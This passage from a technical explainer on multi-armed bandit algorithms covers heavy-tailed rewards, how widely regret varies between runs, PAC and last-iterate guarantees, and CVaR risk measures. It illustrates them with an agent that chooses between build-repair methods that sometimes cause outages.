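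KL-UCB can still waste trials when rewards take more than two values, because it treats every arm as if its rewards were always either the highest or the lowest possible, which is the most variable distribution with a given mean. In a test with exponential rewards cut off at 10, it performed clearly worse than a version designed for exponential rewards. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) provides a version for rewards with any finite set of values, which would suit an agent whose repairs can succeed, fail harmlessly or cause an outage.

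Fan and Glynn show that algorithms whose expected regret matches the Lai-Robbins lower bound are prone to occasional runs with very large regret.

Variance-based bonuses also work in reinforcement learning, the more general problem in which an action changes the situation the agent faces next. *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves regret bounds for this problem that can be sharper than earlier ones when outcomes vary little.

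### Losses without a known limit

So far we have assumed that every failure costs the same. But most outages may cost the company very little and a few an enormous amount, with no obvious upper limit. If extreme losses are common enough, the distribution of losses is heavy-tailed, and the average of past losses becomes a poor estimate of future losses.

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, calculated how inaccurate the ordinary average of the rewards can be. Suppose only the variance v of the rewards is known, and the error bound for an average of n trials may fail at most once in a million times. (Their algorithm already needs this confidence at step 1,000.) The bound is then about 1,730 × √(v/n). They also show that no bound for the average can be better by more than a constant factor, because a single extreme reward can dominate the average.

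Their robust UCB algorithm replaces the average with an estimator that extreme values affect less. They analyse three:

- The truncated mean counts any reward whose size exceeds a threshold as zero, and raises the threshold as trials accumulate.
- The median of means splits the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Its guaranteed error in the example is about 52 × √(v/n).
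- Catoni's estimator gives extreme deviations less weight. Its guaranteed error is about 7.4 × √(v/n), but the learner has to store all past rewards.

With any of these estimators, finite variance is enough for regret of order ln T / Δ, the same as for bounded rewards. With Catoni's estimator, the expected number of plays of an inferior arm is at most about 8v ln T / Δ². In the example with methods A and B, the variance is at most about 25 and the gap is 0.05, so the limit for a million builds is about 1.1 million uses of the worse method, compared with 11 billion for UCB1. The learner needs an upper limit on the variance, which depends on how often outages happen and how much they cost, but it doesn't need to know the highest possible cost of an outage.

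If the variance is infinite, Bubeck and colleagues assume that the reward X has a finite moment of order 1 + ε, meaning that the average of |X|^(1+ε) is finite, with ε between 0 and 1. Finite variance corresponds to ε = 1. Regret still grows as ln T, but the factor that depends on the gap Δ becomes 1/Δ^(1/ε). For a gap of 0.1, this factor is 10 if ε is 1, 100 if ε is 0.5 and 10,000 if ε is 0.25. The worst-case regret rises from about √T to about T^(1/(1+ε)), apart from logarithmic factors.

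No algorithm can avoid this deterioration. The proof uses two arms that almost always give zero reward and occasionally give a large one, with one arm giving it twice as often as the other. For ε = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the large reward is 25, and the arms give it on 0.8% and 0.4% of plays. As with the two repair methods, the learner can tell the arms apart only by waiting for enough of the rare events. The same reasoning applies to losses if the sign of the rewards is changed.

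These estimators also pose a problem for safety because they reduce the influence of rare extreme results, which include costly failures. Suppose the agent applies the truncated mean to method B and has the correct moment bound. After a million steps, its estimate counts every outage in the first 272,000 or so uses of B as zero, which would be about 27 outages. The regret guarantee still holds because the exploration bonus is large enough to cover the error. But the estimate makes B look safer than its record, so anyone who monitors the agent should count outages separately.

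*Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) extends Catoni's estimator to problems where the best arm depends on the situation, such as the type of build. The original algorithm also needs to know both ε and a limit on the corresponding moment, which a company rarely knows. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2024) reviews several methods that drop one or both requirements and presents one that needs neither value. Its regret bound is nearly the same, but it assumes that rewards are symmetric around their mean, so that large gains are as likely as equally large losses. Outages violate this assumption, since a repair that normally brings a benefit of 0.6 might cause a loss of 500 but will never bring a gain of 500. A 2023 method by Marsigli also needs neither value. It assumes truncated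 non-positivity, which roughly means that the best arm's extreme results are mostly losses, and this is closer to the company's situation.

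## How widely regret varies between runs

The regret bounds so far apply to the average over many runs, where a run is one learner working from its first step to its last. Suppose a company deploys 1,000 copies of its repair agent, each of which is one run, and the average regret is 300. Every copy may have a regret of about 300, or one copy may have a regret of 200,000 while the others have about 100 each.

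Most runs stay fairly close to the average. Fan and Glynn cite their earlier results for UCB and Thompson sampling with Gaussian rewards. For two arms with a gap of 0.1, a reward standard deviation of 1 and a million steps, these results give a typical regret of about 276, with a standard deviation between runs of about 105. But the regret tail, the probability that a run ends with regret far above the average, is much heavier than you would expect from these figures.

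### A tail that falls as 1/x

Average regret limits how often bad runs can occur. By Markov's inequality, the probability that regret exceeds x is at most the average regret divided by x. In the example, at most 0.55% of runs can have regret above 50,000, which means using the worse arm on more than half of the steps. Since average regret grows as ln T, the bound on the probability that regret exceeds a fixed fraction of T falls as ln T / T.

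One might expect the true probability to be far below this limit. Fan and Glynn proved that for algorithms tuned to the lowest possible expected regret (those that match the Lai-Robbins bound, such as KL-UCB), it often isn't. In many standard families of rewards, including Gaussian rewards with a known variance,

P(R_T > x) ≈ 1/x

for any x between a small power of T and a fixed share of T. The sign ≈ means that the exponent is correct, while constants and slowly changing factors may differ. In these families the result holds for every problem, so it does not depend on an unlucky choice of arms.

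A company that especially dislikes large losses might look at the average of regret raised to a power p above 1. Runs with regret proportional to T occur with probability about 1/T, so they contribute about T^p × 1/T, or T^(p−1), to that average. With p = 2, the average therefore grows at least roughly in proportion to T, even though average regret grows only as ln T.

### How a run goes wrong

An agent might use KL-UCB to choose between the same two repair methods, with outage rates of 1% and 2%, and receive a reward of 0 for an outage and 1 otherwise. If the safer method causes an outage on each of its first n uses, its index at step t is 1 − t^(−1/n). The index of the riskier method settles near its true success rate of 0.98. The agent therefore tries the safer method again only when t^(−1/n) has fallen to about 0.02, at around step 50ⁿ.

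| Outages in a row at the start | Chance of this | Builds before the agent tries the safer method again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 125,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 6.25 million |

Each additional outage makes the bad start 100 times less likely but the wait 50 times longer. The probability of a wait longer than x therefore falls as x^(−1.18), since ln 100 / ln 50 is 1.18.

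Fan and Glynn prove the general result by comparing the real problem with an altered one in which the best arm has become worse than the second-best. In the altered problem, a tuned learner plays that arm only about ln T times. In the real problem, the best arm therefore has to give unlucky results for only about ln T plays to mislead the learner for the whole run. The probability of such results shrinks exponentially with the number of plays, so over about ln T plays it shrinks only as a power of T.

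Overrating an inferior arm is much less likely to cause large regret, because the learner keeps playing that arm and the new rewards correct its estimate. For regret to be proportional to T, the arm would have to give unusually high rewards over a number of plays proportional to T, which has an exponentially small probability. Fan and Glynn also show that in runs with large regret, the observed averages of the inferior arms are almost always accurate. Someone checking a bad run would find that the agent had correctly estimated the method it kept using but misjudged one it had dropped after a few tries.

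In bad runs, the learner usually settles on the second-best arm. It settles on the third-best only if it is unlucky with both of the better arms. In the families with a 1/x tail, the probability of this falls roughly as 1/x².

### Which rewards have a lighter tail

With Gaussian rewards, a single very low reward can keep the best arm out of use for a long time. If the arm's first reward is roughly √(2 ln x) standard deviations below the second-best arm's mean, it is not played again for about x steps. The probability of this is close to 1/x. The gap between the arms makes little difference because it is small compared with √(2 ln x).

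In the outage example, by contrast, rewards cannot fall below 0, so the learner has to see several outages in a row, and each is less likely on the safer method than on the riskier one. If the best arm fails at rate q and the next-best at rate p, the tail exponent is ln(1/q) / ln(1/p), which is always above 1.

Fan and Glynn find that the exponent is above 1 whenever rewards take their lowest possible value with positive probability. It is also above 1 when losses follow an exponential distribution, and there it equals the ratio of the arms' average losses. The exponent is exactly 1 for continuous families whose low rewards are rarer than in an exponential distribution. In every family they study, it approaches 1 as the two best arms become more alike. It also approaches 1 as failures become rarer while the ratio between the arms' failure rates stays fixed. For outage rates of 0.1% and 0.2%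 the exponent is 1.11, so the tail remains heavy even when failures are rare.

These results cover families in which the mean alone determines the whole distribution. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) studies a version of KL-UCB that needs much weaker assumptions, such as known upper and lower limits on rewards or a known limit on one of their moments. It proves that the tail of the algorithm's regret distribution is no heavier than about 1/x. Neither of these two classes of rewards meets Fan and Glynn's condition for a tail of exactly 1/x, so the tail can be lighter, but its exact rate is still unknown. Panda and Agrawal found the exact rate for rewards limited to a known, finite set of values.

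### When the algorithm's assumptions are wrong

Because the tail is heavy, even a small error in the assumptions about rewards can make average regret grow faster than ln T. Fan and Glynn show that if KL-UCB assumes Gaussian rewards with variance σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the tail exponent becomes σ²/σ₀². If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the probability of regret above x falls only as 1/√x, and average regret grows at least roughly as fast as √T. In simulations with a gap of 0.1, they measured how often the algorithm gave the worse arm at least 80% of its plays. The measured exponents approached the predicted values when the true variance was between 1 and 4 times the assumed one.

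Results that depend on earlier results have a similar effect. In one example, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time overall, but its successes and failures tend to come in streaks, while KL-UCB treats every result as independent. The next table gives the exponents for a gap of 0.1. Its last column applies them to 10,000 copies that each handle a million builds, ignoring constant factors.

| Chance of success after a failure | Chance of success after a success | Tail exponent | Copies in 10,000 that use the worse method for most of the run |
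|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.34 | fewer than 0.001 |
| 70% | 82.5% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 85% | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.58 | 3 |

Builds could easily fail in streaks, for instance while an outside software package is broken. Fan and Glynn assume that each arm's sequence of results advances only when the learner plays that arm, which would not hold if the package were repaired while the learner was playing other arms. The exponents in the table are therefore only a rough guide for such cases.

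### Exploring more to avoid bad runs

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to make KL-UCB explore more. Apart from a small additional term, they multiply the ln t in its index by 1 + b, where b is a number the operator chooses. This multiplies the tail exponent by 1 + b, so the exponent is at least 1 + b in every problem the algorithm was designed for. In simulations of 7,000 steps with Gaussian rewards, values of b from 0 to 0.75 gave exponents close to the predicted 1 to 1.75.

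In the outage example with b = 1, four outages in a row keep the safer method out of use for about 2,500 builds instead of 6.25 million.

Making large regret rarer requires more plays of inferior arms. Fan and Glynn proved that if an algorithm's probability of regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)) in every problem, its expected number of plays of each inferior arm must be at least 1 + b times the Lai-Robbins bound.

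For the two methods with outage rates of 1% and 2%, setting b to 1 raises the Lai-Robbins estimate for a million builds from 3,530 uses of the riskier method to about 7,060. The additional uses cause about 35 more outages than the safer method would have. A run that used the riskier method throughout would cause about 10,000 more, but even without extra exploration the probability of such a run is only about one in ten million. If the agent's assumptions are correct, the extra exploration therefore causes far more outages on average than it prevents.

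The case for extra exploration is stronger when the assumptions may be wrong. With Gaussian rewards, the modified algorithm keeps logarithmic regret as long as the true variance is no more than 1 + b times the assumed variance. Fan and Glynn have no such proof for Gaussian rewards that are correlated over time, but in simulations of 10,000 steps the extra exploration restored the intended exponent of about 1.1. This took about 2.9 times the usual exploration when successive rewards from the same arm had a correlation of 0.45.

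UCB1's large bonus causes many more failures than KL-UCB on average, but it also makes bad runs less likely. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus is equivalent to setting 1 + b to 4 in the Gaussian version of the modified algorithm, so Fan and Glynn's results imply that UCB1's tail exponent is at least 4.

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári studied this trade-off in 2009. They derived upper limits on the regret tail for rewards with known bounds, and these limits fell faster when the algorithm explored more. Fan and Glynn point out that upper limits alone could not show that the tail was heavy.

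### Making bad runs exponentially rare

Even with extra exploration of this kind, the probability of a bad run falls only as a power of T. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) asked whether it could fall exponentially. They call a policy light-tailed if, for some c > 0, the probability of regret proportional to T is at most about exp(−T^c), whatever the arms' mean rewards.

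They proved that no policy can be light-tailed if its expected regret on every fixed problem grows more slowly than any power of T, so none of the standard algorithms with logarithmic regret is light-tailed. The reason is again that such a learner rarely plays an arm that looks inferior. If it gives up on the best arm after m unlucky plays, the probability of that mistake is roughly exp(−m), up to a constant in the exponent, and the tail is light only if m is a power of T.

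A worst-case regret of about √T, on the other hand, leaves room for this much exploration. Their policy is an ordinary UCB algorithm with a different exploration bonus. For noise of size σ, the two bonuses after n plays of an arm are

standard bonus = σ√(η ln T / n)

new bonus = σ√(η T ln T) / n

where η is a constant that sets how much the learner explores. The new bonus is larger by a factor of √(T/n), so the learner divides roughly its first √T plays between both arms whatever the results. But it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so later on the learner concentrates on the arm that looks best.

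A simplified version of their proof shows why the 1/n matters. Write A for σ√(ηT ln T), so that the bonus is A/n. For the best arm to look clearly inferior after n plays, its observed mean must be too low by at least Δ/2 + A/n, where Δ is the gap. The probability of this is at most

exp(−n (Δ/2 + A/n)² / (2σ²))

The square of a sum is at least four times the product of its two terms, so (Δ/2 + A/n)² is at least 2ΔA/n. The n cancels, so the probability is at most exp(−ΔA/σ²) for every n. Since A grows slightly faster than √T, this bound falls exponentially in √T. With the standard bonus, the same calculation gives a bound that falls only as a power of T.

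For K arms, the worst-case probability that a refined version of the policy has regret above x falls approximately as exp(−x/√(KT)). The growth rates also hold even if the value of σ is wrong, unlike those of standard UCB.

The new bonus increases regret more on easy problems, where the gap between the arms is larger. With a gap of 0.1, a standard deviation of 1, η = 4 and a million steps, setting the two arms' indices equal and ignoring noise gives about 4,800 plays of the worse arm under the standard bonus and 68,900 under the new one. Regret rises from about 480 to 6,900. With a gap of 0.01, regret roughly doubles, from about 1,700 to 3,500.

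Simchi-Levi and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations of 500 steps with two arms whose mean rewards were 0.2 and 0.8. Always playing the better arm would earn 400 on average. At the lowest exploration setting, standard UCB averaged about 350, but a visible group of runs earned only around 100, the average for always playing the worse arm. The new version averaged 393 and had almost no such runs.

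The averages were similar with each at its best setting, at 390 and 393. All the settings explored less than standard UCB should with this much noise, so the experiment shows more about the effects of setting exploration too low than about how a well-tuned UCB performs.

### Between logarithmic and square-root regret

Intermediate choices are possible too. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, describe a policy by two numbers, α and β. Its worst-case regret grows about as T^α, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1, and its regret on any fixed problem grows about as T^β, where 0 ≤ β ≤ α. Standard UCB has α = 1/2 and β = 0, while the light-tailed policy from their earlier paper has α = β = 1/2.

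Their bonus is the smaller of two terms:

η₁ (T/K)^α √(ln T) / n

η₂ √(T^β ln T / n)

The β term applies while an arm has few plays and determines how much unlucky evidence the learner needs before it stops playing that arm. The α term applies after about T^(2α−β) plays and limits regret when the gaps are small. Raising α or β allows a lighter tail but increases expected regret.

On a fixed problem, the lowest achievable probability of regret above x is about exp(−T^β) if the policy knows the number of steps, T, in advance, and about exp(−x^β) if it doesn't. For example, with β = 1/4 and a million steps, the probability of regret above 10,000 is about 2 in 100 trillion if the policy knows T and 1 in 22,000 if it doesn't, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

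The difference arises because a policy that doesn't know T must act early on as if the run might end soon. By step x it has made only about x^β exploratory plays, so it can be misled and lose about x before it recovers. When β equals α, knowing T makes no difference to the worst case over all problems. A company that deploys a repair agent seldom knows how many builds it will handle, so the weaker limit is more relevant.

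Salomon and Audibert noticed an early form of this difference in 2011. According to Simchi-Levi and colleagues, the pair showed that a policy with logarithmic regret that does not use T cannot even guarantee that the probability of regret well above its average falls as a power of T.

### Bad runs across many copies

If the number of bad plays in a run exceeds x with a probability of about 1/x, the unluckiest of M independent copies makes about M bad plays, up to the length of the run. With a gap of 0.1 and Gaussian rewards, a typical copy plays the worse arm about 2,800 times in a million steps. About one copy in 10,000 would play it at least 10,000 times, and about one in a million would play it on nearly every step. With twice the exploration, the probability of exceeding x falls to about 1/x², so the probability of even 100,000 bad plays is around 1 in 10 billion.

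This assumes that the copies learn separately. If they pool their results, there is only one run, so a bad start is much less likely to happen at all, but it would affect every copy.

A bad run here is one in which the agent settles on a worse arm for a long time. A single disastrous event does not make a run bad in this sense, because regret leaves out the luck of individual outcomes. A run with high regret can even have fewer costly failures. In the earlier example, method B has the higher average reward but sometimes takes the web shop offline. An early outage might lead an agent to avoid B for the rest of its run. The agent's regret would then grow by 0.05 per build, but the agent would cause no further outages.

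Rare, expensive failures also make the light-tailed policy slow to learn. Simchi-Levi and colleagues define σ so that the probability of a reward deviating from its mean by x or more, in a given direction, is at most exp(−x²/(2σ²)). For an outage that costs 500 and occurs once in 10,000 builds, σ must be at least about 116, although the standard deviation of B's rewards is only 5. With η = 4, the bonus is still about 1.7 after half a million uses of each method. That is more than thirty times the gap between A and B, so the agent would divide its first million builds almost equally between them.

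## Guarantees on the number and timing of mistakes

Even when total regret is low, the losses can come at a bad time. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent's regret over a million builds is at most 1,000. The agent could choose correctly on the first 999,000 builds, then use a repair method that always fails instead of one that always works on each of the last 1,000.

Stronger guarantees limit how many mistakes a learner makes or when it can make them. A mistake here is a step on which the learner plays an inferior arm, whatever the outcome, and the mistake's size is that arm's gap.

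### From total regret to single steps

Each of the following guarantees holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the operator chooses δ, for example 0.05.

A high-probability regret bound limits the total size of the mistakes in one run. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that such a bound would not distinguish a drug's rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects. A limit of 1,000 over a million steps implies that at most 10,000 mistakes have a size of 0.1 or more. But regret bounds grow with the number of steps, so a learner that runs forever can stay within its bound and still make infinitely many mistakes of the maximum size.

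A PAC bound (for "probably approximately correct") sets a tolerance ε, unrelated to the ε of epsilon-greedy, and limits the number of larger mistakes over an endless run:

P(N_ε > F(ε, δ)) ≤ δ

where N_ε is the number of mistakes larger than ε and F is the limit. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the limit is 1,000, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes larger than 0.1, however long it runs. It may still lose 0.1 on every other step, which comes to almost 100,000 over a million steps. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms really do behave like this, because they stop learning once they have found a choice within the tolerance.

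A uniform-PAC bound, which Dann and colleagues introduced, applies to all tolerances at once:

P(N_ε > F(ε, δ) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ

Suppose a learner makes at most 10/ε² mistakes larger than ε. It then makes at most 1,000 mistakes larger than 0.1, at most 40 larger than 0.5 and at most ten of full size. It can't lose 0.1 per step indefinitely, because the number of mistakes larger than 0.05 is also limited. Its regret over a million steps is at most about 6,300. But the ten full-size mistakes could still happen in the last ten steps.

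Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the size of the mistake at every step:

P(Δ_t ≤ F(δ, t) for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

where Δ_t is the gap of the arm played at step t. With a limit of √(10/t), the learner makes no mistake larger than 0.1 after step 1,000, and at step one million the limit is about 0.003. This implies the uniform-PAC bound in the example, since mistakes larger than ε can happen only before step 10/ε². Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a limit that shrinks faster than 1/√t on every problem, because its regret would then be lower than any algorithm can achieve.

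### Why UCB keeps returning to bad arms

In round t, UCB1 gives an arm that has been played n times a bonus of √(2 ln t / n). This bonus keeps growing while the learner does not play the arm, so the arm's index eventually exceeds the best arm's.

Suppose one repair method always works and another always fails. UCB1 never stops trying the failing method. After n uses, it tries that method again once the method's exploration bonus exceeds about 1, which happens around build e^(n/2), so each use comes at a build number about 1.65 times the previous one. UCB1 uses the failing method about 27 times in the first million builds and about 14 more times by the billionth.

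Liu and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that UCB algorithms with a ln t bonus cannot satisfy their guarantee. Under the guarantee, the limit on the size of a mistake would eventually fall below the smallest gap, and from then on the learner could not play any inferior arm. But the growing bonus always forces the learner to play an inferior arm again.

An algorithm called lil'UCB avoids this with a bonus that depends only on the arm's own number of plays. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the bonus after n plays (for n of at least 3) is

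√((ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n)

An arm's index now stays constant while the arm is not being played, so the learner plays each inferior arm only finitely often. Liu and colleagues describe lil'UCB as near-optimal in the uniform-PAC sense. Dann and colleagues used a similar bonus in UBEV, their uniform-PAC algorithm for reinforcement learning.

The last mistake of lil'UCB can still come very late. After many plays, the bonus of an inferior arm is only slightly larger than its gap. The learner plays that arm again only when the best arm's bonus falls below this small excess, which may take very many steps. For two arms with fixed rewards and a small gap Δ, Liu and colleagues prove that the last mistake comes after at least order 1/Δ⁴ steps. A near-optimal guarantee of their kind would rule out mistakes after about 1/Δ² steps, apart from logarithmic factors.

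### Dropping an arm for good

Elimination algorithms stop playing an arm permanently once the evidence against it is strong enough. Successive elimination starts with all K arms active and plays them in turn. After n plays of an arm, it allows for an error in the observed mean of

w(n) = √(ln(4Kn²/δ) / (2n))

The learner drops an arm if the arm's observed mean plus a margin w is below another active arm's observed mean minus w. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean always lies within this margin of its observed mean, in which case the learner never drops the best arm. It drops inferior arms as the margins shrink.

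The next table compares the algorithms for two repair methods with a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05 (UCB1 does not use δ). The figures come from applying each rule to fixed rewards, without noise.

| Algorithm | Uses of the worse method in the first 8,740 builds | In the first million builds | In an endless run | Last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 830 | 2,500 | no limit | never stops |
| lil'UCB | 400 | 630 | 666 | around build 1.6 billion |
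| Successive elimination | 4,370 | 4,370 | 4,370 | around build 8,740 |

Successive elimination makes about five times as many early mistakes as UCB1, and UCB1 takes about three billion builds to make as many mistakes in total. Liu and colleagues likewise expect optimistic algorithms to have lower regret than elimination algorithms at first and higher regret later. They suggest that finding the crossover point would help people decide when to use elimination algorithms in high-stakes settings.

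The crossover comes much sooner if the worse method is very bad. When one method always works and the other always fails, successive elimination uses the failing one 23 times, all within the first 46 builds. UCB1's use of the failing method passes 23 at around build 134,000.

For successive elimination, Liu and colleagues prove that every arm still active at step t has a gap of at most

√(14K ln(4Kt²/δ) / t)

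which is near-optimal, since apart from the logarithm it shrinks as 1/√t. They prove similar limits for phased elimination, which compares arms only at the end of increasingly long rounds. They also show how to add elimination to certain algorithms designed for rewards that an opponent may choose.

Their method for reinforcement learning eliminates whole policies, which are rules that assign an action to each situation. The limit again shrinks at the near-optimal rate, but the computation becomes impractical even for small problems. With ten situations, three actions and episodes of five steps, the algorithm would have to compare 3⁵⁰ policies, or about 7 × 10²³.

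### The conflict with expected regret

An elimination algorithm that drops the best arm by mistake never plays it again. If the probability of this mistake is at most δ = 0.05 and the gap is 0.1, the mistake can add as much as 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to expected regret at every step, or 5,000 over a million steps. Expected regret then grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, even though regret is low in at least 95% of runs.

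Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret at every horizon (number of steps T) and a finite PAC bound at small tolerances on all two-armed problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that their guarantee cannot come with sublinear expected regret at every horizon either, because it implies a uniform-PAC bound.

The proof compares two problems. In the first, method A succeeds 60% of the time and method B 50%. If the tolerance is below 0.1, a PAC bound means that the learner probably uses B at most N times, for some finite N. In the second problem, B succeeds 70% of the time instead. Each failure of B is then 0.6 times as likely as before (0.3 instead of 0.5), and each success is more likely. Any record with at most N uses of B is therefore at least 0.6^N times as likely as in the first problem. This factor may be tiny, but it does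 not shrink as the run goes on. So there is a fixed positive probability that the learner uses B, now the better method, at most N times and loses an average of 0.1 on every other step.

The conflict matters much less for a company that knows how long its agent will run. In the example with a gap of 0.1, a company that expects a million builds can set δ to one in a million. Wrongly dropping the best method then adds at most 0.1 to expected regret over the whole run, and successive elimination uses the worse method about 6,700 times before dropping it, instead of 4,370. If the agent has no planned end, any fixed δ eventually leads to linear expected regret.

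Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, object that all these guarantees accept a fixed probability of catastrophic failure, meaning infinitely many bad decisions. They also point out that the impossibility proof assumes a deterministic learner, whose past results fully determine its next choice. A learner that randomizes its choices, such as Thompson sampling, can have both sublinear expected regret and a PAC bound at every tolerance if the size of a mistake is measured as the average gap over the arms it might choose.

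This way of counting is less reassuring for costly failures. If the learner has a one in 1,000 chance on each build of using a method that always fails, the average gap is only 0.001. At a tolerance of 0.1, this never counts as a mistake, although the failures continue.

Such plays can continue under Tsallis-INF, another algorithm that chooses at random. After t steps, the estimated total loss of an arm with gap Δ is about Δt higher than that of the best arm. The algorithm divides this difference by about √t, and the probability of playing the arm is roughly 4 divided by the square of the result, or 4/(Δ²t). With a gap of 0.1, this is about one in 2,500 at step one million. *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (Zhan, Han and Zhang, 2025) proves that the expected loss at step t does fall as 1/t, and that it can't fall faster when there is a single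 best arm. The sum of the probabilities of a bad play over T steps grows as ln T, so the expected number of bad plays has no upper limit.

Their result limits the expected loss at each step, which a logarithmic regret bound alone does not. But its constant contains a factor of 1/Δ⁸, which is 100 million when the gap Δ is 0.1, so the proven limit gives very little information about the first million steps.

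### Average quality and costly failures

All these guarantees measure mistakes by the gap, and therefore by average reward. Method B from the earlier example has the best average reward, so an agent that always uses it never makes a mistake in this sense. The agent still causes about 100 outages per million builds.

When failures are rare, elimination can also take a long time to remove the riskier method. With outage rates of 1% and 2%, successive elimination needs about 636,000 uses of each method before it drops the worse one. It uses the riskier method on half of the first million builds, which causes about 10,000 outages. The corresponding figures were 2,280 for UCB1 and 71 for KL-UCB. Like UCB1's bonus, the margin w(n) is not adjusted for the low variance of a reliable method's results.

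Expensive failures cause a similar delay. If an outage costs 500, the rescaled gap between methods A and B is 0.0001, and the agent would alternate between them for about 20 billion builds.

Early steps remain unprotected even when the gap is large. For two arms and δ = 0.05, the limit for successive elimination is above 1 for roughly the first 490 steps, so it allows mistakes of any size. It falls below 0.1 only after about 77,000 steps. Liu and colleagues motivate their guarantee with clinical trials, where patients should get better treatments as data accumulate. The guarantee protects later patients, but in a trial of two treatments, successive elimination gives half of the patients the worse one until it has enough evidence to drop it. Protection from the first step requires something known in advance, such as a safe baseline policy.

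An operator can at least monitor when the protection begins. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) recommends policy certificates, which use the data collected so far to put an upper limit on how far the current policy falls short of the best one. The operator deploys the policy only once this limit is below the chosen tolerance. Method B would still pass this test, because it also compares average rewards.

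A separate cost limit can account for outages, but it makes guarantees for the current policy harder to obtain. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) reduces the number of episodes needed to reach a tolerance ε from order 1/ε¹⁴ to order 1/ε⁶ in a standard setting. For a tolerance of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number falls from 100 trillion to one million.

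## Penalising bad tails and capping the failure rate

The guarantees so far are all based on ranking arms by average reward. A company that cares more about failures can change the agent's target, either by ranking repair methods with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight, or by setting a limit on the failure rate and having the agent become more cautious after each failure and bolder after each success.

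### Measuring the risk of an arm

Suppose a risky repair method gives a reward of 1 on 99% of builds and −50 on the other 1%, while a steady method always gives 0.4. The risky method's average reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, so a learner with low regret eventually uses it on nearly every build. Using it on a million builds would cause about 10,000 failures.

A simple way to include risk is to penalise variance. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, rank each arm by its mean-variance, a measure that comes from the theory of investment:

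MV_i = σ_i² − ρ × μ_i

where σ_i² is the variance of the arm's rewards, μ_i is their mean and ρ sets how much risk the operator tolerates. The best arm is the one with the lowest value. If ρ is zero, only variance matters, and if ρ is very large, only the mean does. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016) interprets the formula as a way of minimising variance for a given average reward. In the example, the risky method has a variance of about 25.7 and the steady method has none, so the steady method wins unless ρ is above about 286.

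But mean-variance also penalises unusually good results. Suppose a third method yields 0.4 on 99% of builds and 50 on the rest. It is never worse than the steady method, yet mean-variance ranks it lower whenever ρ is below about 49. Sani and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest conditional value at risk (CVaR) as an alternative.

The CVaR at level α is the average of the worst α share of outcomes. For the risky method and α = 5%, a fifth of these outcomes are failures and the rest are ordinary rewards of 1, so the CVaR is 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 1 = −9.2. The steady method's CVaR is 0.4, so it wins easily. The general formula is

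CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − X, 0)] / α }

where X is the reward. The maximum occurs when b is the α-quantile, the level that separates the worst α share of rewards from the rest.

That quantile, called value at risk, is also a common risk measure, but it would be a poor choice here. The risky method fails on only 1% of builds, so its 5% quantile is 1 and the failures do not affect value at risk. They do affect CVaR, but CVaR is harder to estimate. According to *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019), strong guarantees for estimates of value at risk need no assumptions about how extreme the rewards can be, while those for CVaR are harder to obtain.

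### What a CVaR target changes

If an arm normally brings a reward of v, and fails with a probability p no higher than α at a cost of C, the formula gives

CVaR = v − C × p / α

The average reward is v − C × p, so a 5% CVaR counts each failure twenty times. In this simple case, the company could get the same ranking by multiplying the cost of an outage by 20. CVaR is more useful when rewards vary continuously and there is no clear line between an ordinary result and a failure.

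A CVaR learner can still prefer an arm that sometimes fails. In the earlier example, method A always brings 0.5, while method B brings 0.6 but causes an outage costing 500 on one build in 10,000. B's 5% CVaR is 0.6 − 500 × 0.0001 × 20 = −0.4, so the learner prefers A. It would switch to B if B caused fewer than one outage in 100,000 builds. A learner that maximises average reward would prefer B at any rate below one in 5,000.

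The choice also depends on whether the company cares about the worst builds or the worst totals. Sani and colleagues point out that the arm with the least risk on a single step may not be the best choice over many steps. Over 1,000 builds, the steady method earns 400, while the worst 5% of the risky method's totals average only about 130. But the risky method's total becomes more predictable relative to its size as builds accumulate, and after roughly 14,000 builds even the worst 5% of its totals average more than the steady method earns. A company that can absorb each failure and cares only about its yearly total may therefore prefer the risky method, even if it strongly dislikes bad years.

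### How a CVaR bandit explores

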